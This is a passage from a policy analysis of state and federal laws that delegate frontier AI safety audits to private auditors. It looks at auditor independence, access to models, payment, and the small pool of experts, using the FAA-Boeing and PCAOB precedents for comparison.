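TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill and warned that different states would write conflicting rules. It cited an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. A developer operating in many states could face several incompatible sets of "best practices." TechNet's objection also applies to staffing, because five states with different criteria would need five groups of experts to maintain them. The enacted law partly addresses this by directing GovOps to follow existing professional standards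 where practicable and to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere.

In comments quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to judge auditing methods in health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The committee's staff suggested giving the commission more employees or using working groups. California chose working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These members will bring knowledge that GovOps lacks, but some of them will help write the criteria for the people who assess their employers.

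The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was listed as an opponent in January 2026, along with the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, and the Children's Advocacy Institute. Their opposition was probably related to the liability protection, which would have made it harder to sue AI companies, but the Senate's analysis lists the names without their reasons. None of the three was among the registered opponents in July. The foundation's view of the enacted law is unclear.

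### What California's auditor laws leave to the state

SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates," as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The company chooses the IVO. The law gives the IVO no right to see a model, so the IVO has to negotiate access in its contract. If the company offers only the public version of its model, the IVO can refuse the job or accept it and do a weaker assessment.

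GovOps can suspend or remove an IVO for dishonest applications, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity or incompetence. Each IVO sends the agency a yearly report on its own methods, funding and governance, starting at least 12 months after its designation, and may redact trade secrets and security details. SB 813 doesn't tell GovOps to inspect finished assessments, so the agency could oversee an IVO without ever reading one.

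According to the text of AB 1405 at CalMatters, an auditor registers by submitting its contact details, its certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure, along with the basis for any claims about the procedure's accuracy. Its staff must collectively have the skills each audit requires. It can't audit its own work or assign anyone who helped the company run the audited system in the past 12 months.

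The enacted version of AB 1405 bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job at a company only while they are auditing it. The 2025 version also barred them from working there for 12 months afterward, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations. Under the enacted version, an auditor could apply for a job at OpenAI as soon as they finished reviewing its controls.

The auditor gives its report to the company, not to GovOps. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, information that would be very useful to a regulator. GovOps can obtain information when it investigates a complaint, but the people most likely to notice a bad audit are employees of the auditor or the company. The law protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct. Even so, a system that relies on complaints will probably miss bad audits that everyone involved is happy with.

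AB 1405 also lets licensed accountants follow their profession's rules instead of many of the new ones. California's accountancy board had warned that the earlier bill would create overlapping regulators and inconsistent audits. The exemption reduces the overlap, but the board's investigators, who know about independence and record keeping, may not be able to tell whether an auditor tested a model properly.

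### Illinois and the proposals that go further

In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor and presumably pays it. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, which is much better access than California guarantees. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations, assess internal controls, describe its methods and name the people who did the work.

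The auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises. If a developer's safety framework says that it will test for bioweapons risk before every release, the auditor checks that the tests happened but doesn't have to repeat them. So a developer with a weak framework could get a clean report, and the state would need its own biologist to notice the weakness.

New York is also considering a bill that would require annual outside audits, RAISE Act 2.0, introduced in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even one without much revenue. Fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Developers would submit quarterly reports on research done by AI, and a senior officer would have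 to certify the company's filings.

Those quarterly reports would add 40 documents a year if ten developers filed them. They would also be more technical than most of what New York's oversight office, DIGIT, will receive in 2027. For example, if a company reported that AI did 30% of its research, an examiner would have to judge whether that figure measured anything meaningful.

New York could also license the outside examiners, or let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses. Licensing examiners would require experts to write the entry standards, but they would do most of that work before the first audits. A limit on computing power would be much harder to administer. DIGIT would have to show that training with more computing power was dangerous, then defend an order that might cost the developer billions of dollars. It couldn't rely on the developer's own auditor for that.

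The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to check them twice a year, and to give it unredacted records. A federal center would set auditors' qualifications, review their results and discipline bad auditors. This system is more complete than any state's, but it depends on the center having enough staff to run it.

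| Design | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor can see | What the government must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | Whatever the contract allows | Applicants' skills, methods and conflicts; whether to remove an IVO |
| AB 1405 | The audited company | Whatever the company provides; the report lists gaps | Registrations and complaints |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably needed | The redacted report, and whether to sue the developer |
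| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | Probably the developer | Unclear | Probably audit results and reports on AI-run research |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | The developer hires a licensed IVO | Unredacted records, and access to staff | Licenses, audit results and discipline |

Federal law might override state rules on private auditors. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require regular reviews of developers by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department and would override some state rules on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state rules on third-party audits, including those in Illinois, as the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains. A state that had trained staff to supervise auditors could still have them review evidence from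 federal audits, if the state could obtain that evidence.

### Whether delegation saves expertise

Checking someone else's tests is faster than running your own. Employing 14 people to repeat a tenth of the work, at $400,000 each, would cost $5.7 million a year, compared with $35 million to $50 million for doing all of it. A few lawyers and administrators might bring the team to 20.

The 10% is an assumption, and a state could choose a lower figure. But the team can't shrink in proportion to the number of models, because a biologist can't check hacking tests. Two specialists for each of the four main threats would make eight people, and losing one would leave the state with a single expert on that threat. Even a state that checks only a handful of audits therefore needs six to ten experts.

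A state without those experts may not notice a bad audit. Suppose an auditor tests only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, and reports that it refused all 500 requests for help growing a dangerous pathogen. A lawyer could read the report without realizing that the auditor should also have tested the model with its safeguards off.

The state also needs access to the same model the auditor used, sometimes with the safeguards off, so that it can repeat the tests. None of the enacted state laws gives an agency that access. Without it, even 14 excellent engineers could only read the auditor's account of its work. A legislature that delegates testing should give the supervising agency the same access as the auditor, even if the agency rarely uses it.

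### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of approving new aircraft designs to manufacturers. During the development of the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees helped check the company's work on the agency's behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The agency kept more of the work at first but eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

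The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't understand how much it had changed. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work delegated by the FAA said they felt undue pressure.

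The people who checked Boeing's aircraft worked for Boeing, so they were likely under more pressure than an outside AI auditor would be. Illinois and California both restrict financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, which answers part of the objection. But independent auditors wouldn't have fixed the problem inside the FAA, whose officials depended on Boeing to tell them which changes mattered and were too few to find out for themselves.

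The FAA had one supervisor for about every 33 Boeing employees. At that ratio, a state would have four people supervising 142 private AI evaluators, or one for each major threat. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to take back some control, including the power to approve each employee Boeing appoints to these roles. States could start with the same power by approving the lead evaluators for each threat instead of only their firm.

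### How inspectors check financial auditors

Financial auditing is a more encouraging precedent, but an expensive one. States had been licensing accountants for decades when Enron collapsed in 2001, and Enron's auditor was one of the biggest accounting firms in the world. Congress decided that licenses and professional standards weren't enough, and in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors check whether the evidence in audit files supports the auditors' conclusions.

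The board is a nonprofit corporation, so it doesn't use the federal pay scale. In 2024 its chair earned about $673,000. That year the board had roughly 900 staff and a budget of about $385 million, funded mainly by fees that the law imposes on public companies and stockbrokers.

In 2023, those inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. In 2024, the figure was 39%. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these auditors are experienced professionals who have detailed standards and know that an inspector may read their files. AI auditors will have newer methods, and in California and Illinois it will be nobody's regular job to inspect them.

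Some former employees of the board took confidential lists of planned inspections to KPMG, which used them to improve the files inspectors were going to read. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019, partly for this. An AI inspector who left for an audit firm with a list of the state's secret test questions could do similar damage, so the state would have to change its tests when key staff leave.

A state version of the board for AI wouldn't need 900 people, because it would check perhaps ten developers instead of thousands of public companies. The board's legal form might be more useful to copy than its size. California, New York and Illinois could set up a joint nonprofit with 20 experts, pay them what METR pays, and charge developers for the cost. The states would have to agree on common standards and pass new laws, which could take years. But each state would then have access to a full team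 without having to hire AI evaluators as civil servants.

### Who pays the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep it happy. SB 813 bans paying for a good result, but a harsh report could still lose the auditor next year's contract. This matters more in AI than in ordinary accounting because there are so few customers. An auditor with eight clients of similar size loses an eighth of its income if one leaves.

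*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how much the payment system can matter. It reports an experiment with nearly 500 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private pollution auditors. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

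States could copy random assignment and central payment at little cost. New York can already charge developers for its oversight, and its legislature could let the state collect audit fees in the same way and choose the auditor. Random assignment would work badly if only one firm could test for a particular threat, though the state could still set the fee. The repeated measurements are harder to copy. A technician with some equipment can measure smoke from a chimney, but repeating a test of a frontier model takes the scarce experts that states are trying to do without.

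Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework similarly proposes government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any single developer. It would also let evaluators publish their concerns freely, except for confidential information. Anthropic has an interest in how the system works because it would be one of the companies under review, but the proposal would make it harder for a developer to pressure evaluators.

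### How many auditors there are

The AI auditing field is small. The California business groups that opposed AB 1405 called it "virtually non-existent," though they had a reason to exaggerate. Nobody publishes a full count, and California's registry won't provide one until 2029.

Outside testers that developers have named in reports on their models include METR for autonomous abilities, Apollo Research for deception, Irregular for hacking and SecureBio for biology. FAR.AI and Gray Swan specialize in getting around safeguards. With a few less prominent groups, roughly six to ten organizations can do serious work on a frontier model, though most cover only one or two threats. If each has 25 to 40 technical staff, which is a guess, the total is 150 to 400 people.

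Examining every major model would take 142 people in the middle case, which private auditors could barely supply. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match that commitment. If eight developers each hosted ten evaluators all year, that would take another 80 people from the same pool. The two jobs together would take 222 people, more than the low estimate of how many are available.

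Governments recruit from the same groups. If California hired five of Apollo's best researchers to supervise auditors, supervision would improve but the audits would get worse. Delegation would also do little to relieve the shortage if auditors hired from national institutes, because those experts would only be changing employers. The British institute would be a natural place for a new audit firm to recruit.

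Supporters can reply that regular contracts would bring new people into the field. A security engineer at a bank has little reason to learn how to test AI agents today, but might if Illinois created steady demand for the work. One audit could also serve several states, while five state teams would repeat each other's tests. Both points are reasonable. Shared audits would help almost immediately if states agreed to accept them. Training new evaluators takes longer, and developers will try to hire the good ones.

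The shortage is much less serious for compliance audits like the ones in Illinois. Accounting firms employ thousands of people who can check whether a company followed its own procedures, and each audit might need only a few AI specialists. California could create more of this work. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) lists SB 1119, which the legislature passed in August to require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Those audits would add to the demand for auditors and some machine learning engineers, but not for the few biologists who can test frontier models.
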